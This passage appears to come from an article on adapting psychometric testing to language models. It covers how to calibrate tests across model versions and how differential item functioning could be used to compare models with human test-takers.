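It is also unclear which population a new test should be calibrated on. A model with a different prompt or an updated version of it might count as the same test-taker or a new one. Wang and colleagues suggest deciding by how much the answers vary. If they vary about as little as one person's answers on different days, they could count as repeated measurements, and if they vary as much as answers from different people, they could count as a population. Sühr and colleagues add that the thousands of public models derive from a few originals, and that new models appear quickly. A test calibrated on this year's models may need recalibrating for next year's.

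Tests made only for machines can't show how a model compares with a person, which is what many people use human tests to find out. Wang and colleagues propose using differential item functioning to find items that work equally well for both. This method compares people and models with the same overall ability and flags any item that one group gets right more often. Removing the flagged items would make the comparison fairer but could also make it misleading. For example, if models invented legal cases more often than equally knowledgeable lawyers did, the method would flag an item that tested for this, even though a law firm would want to keep it.
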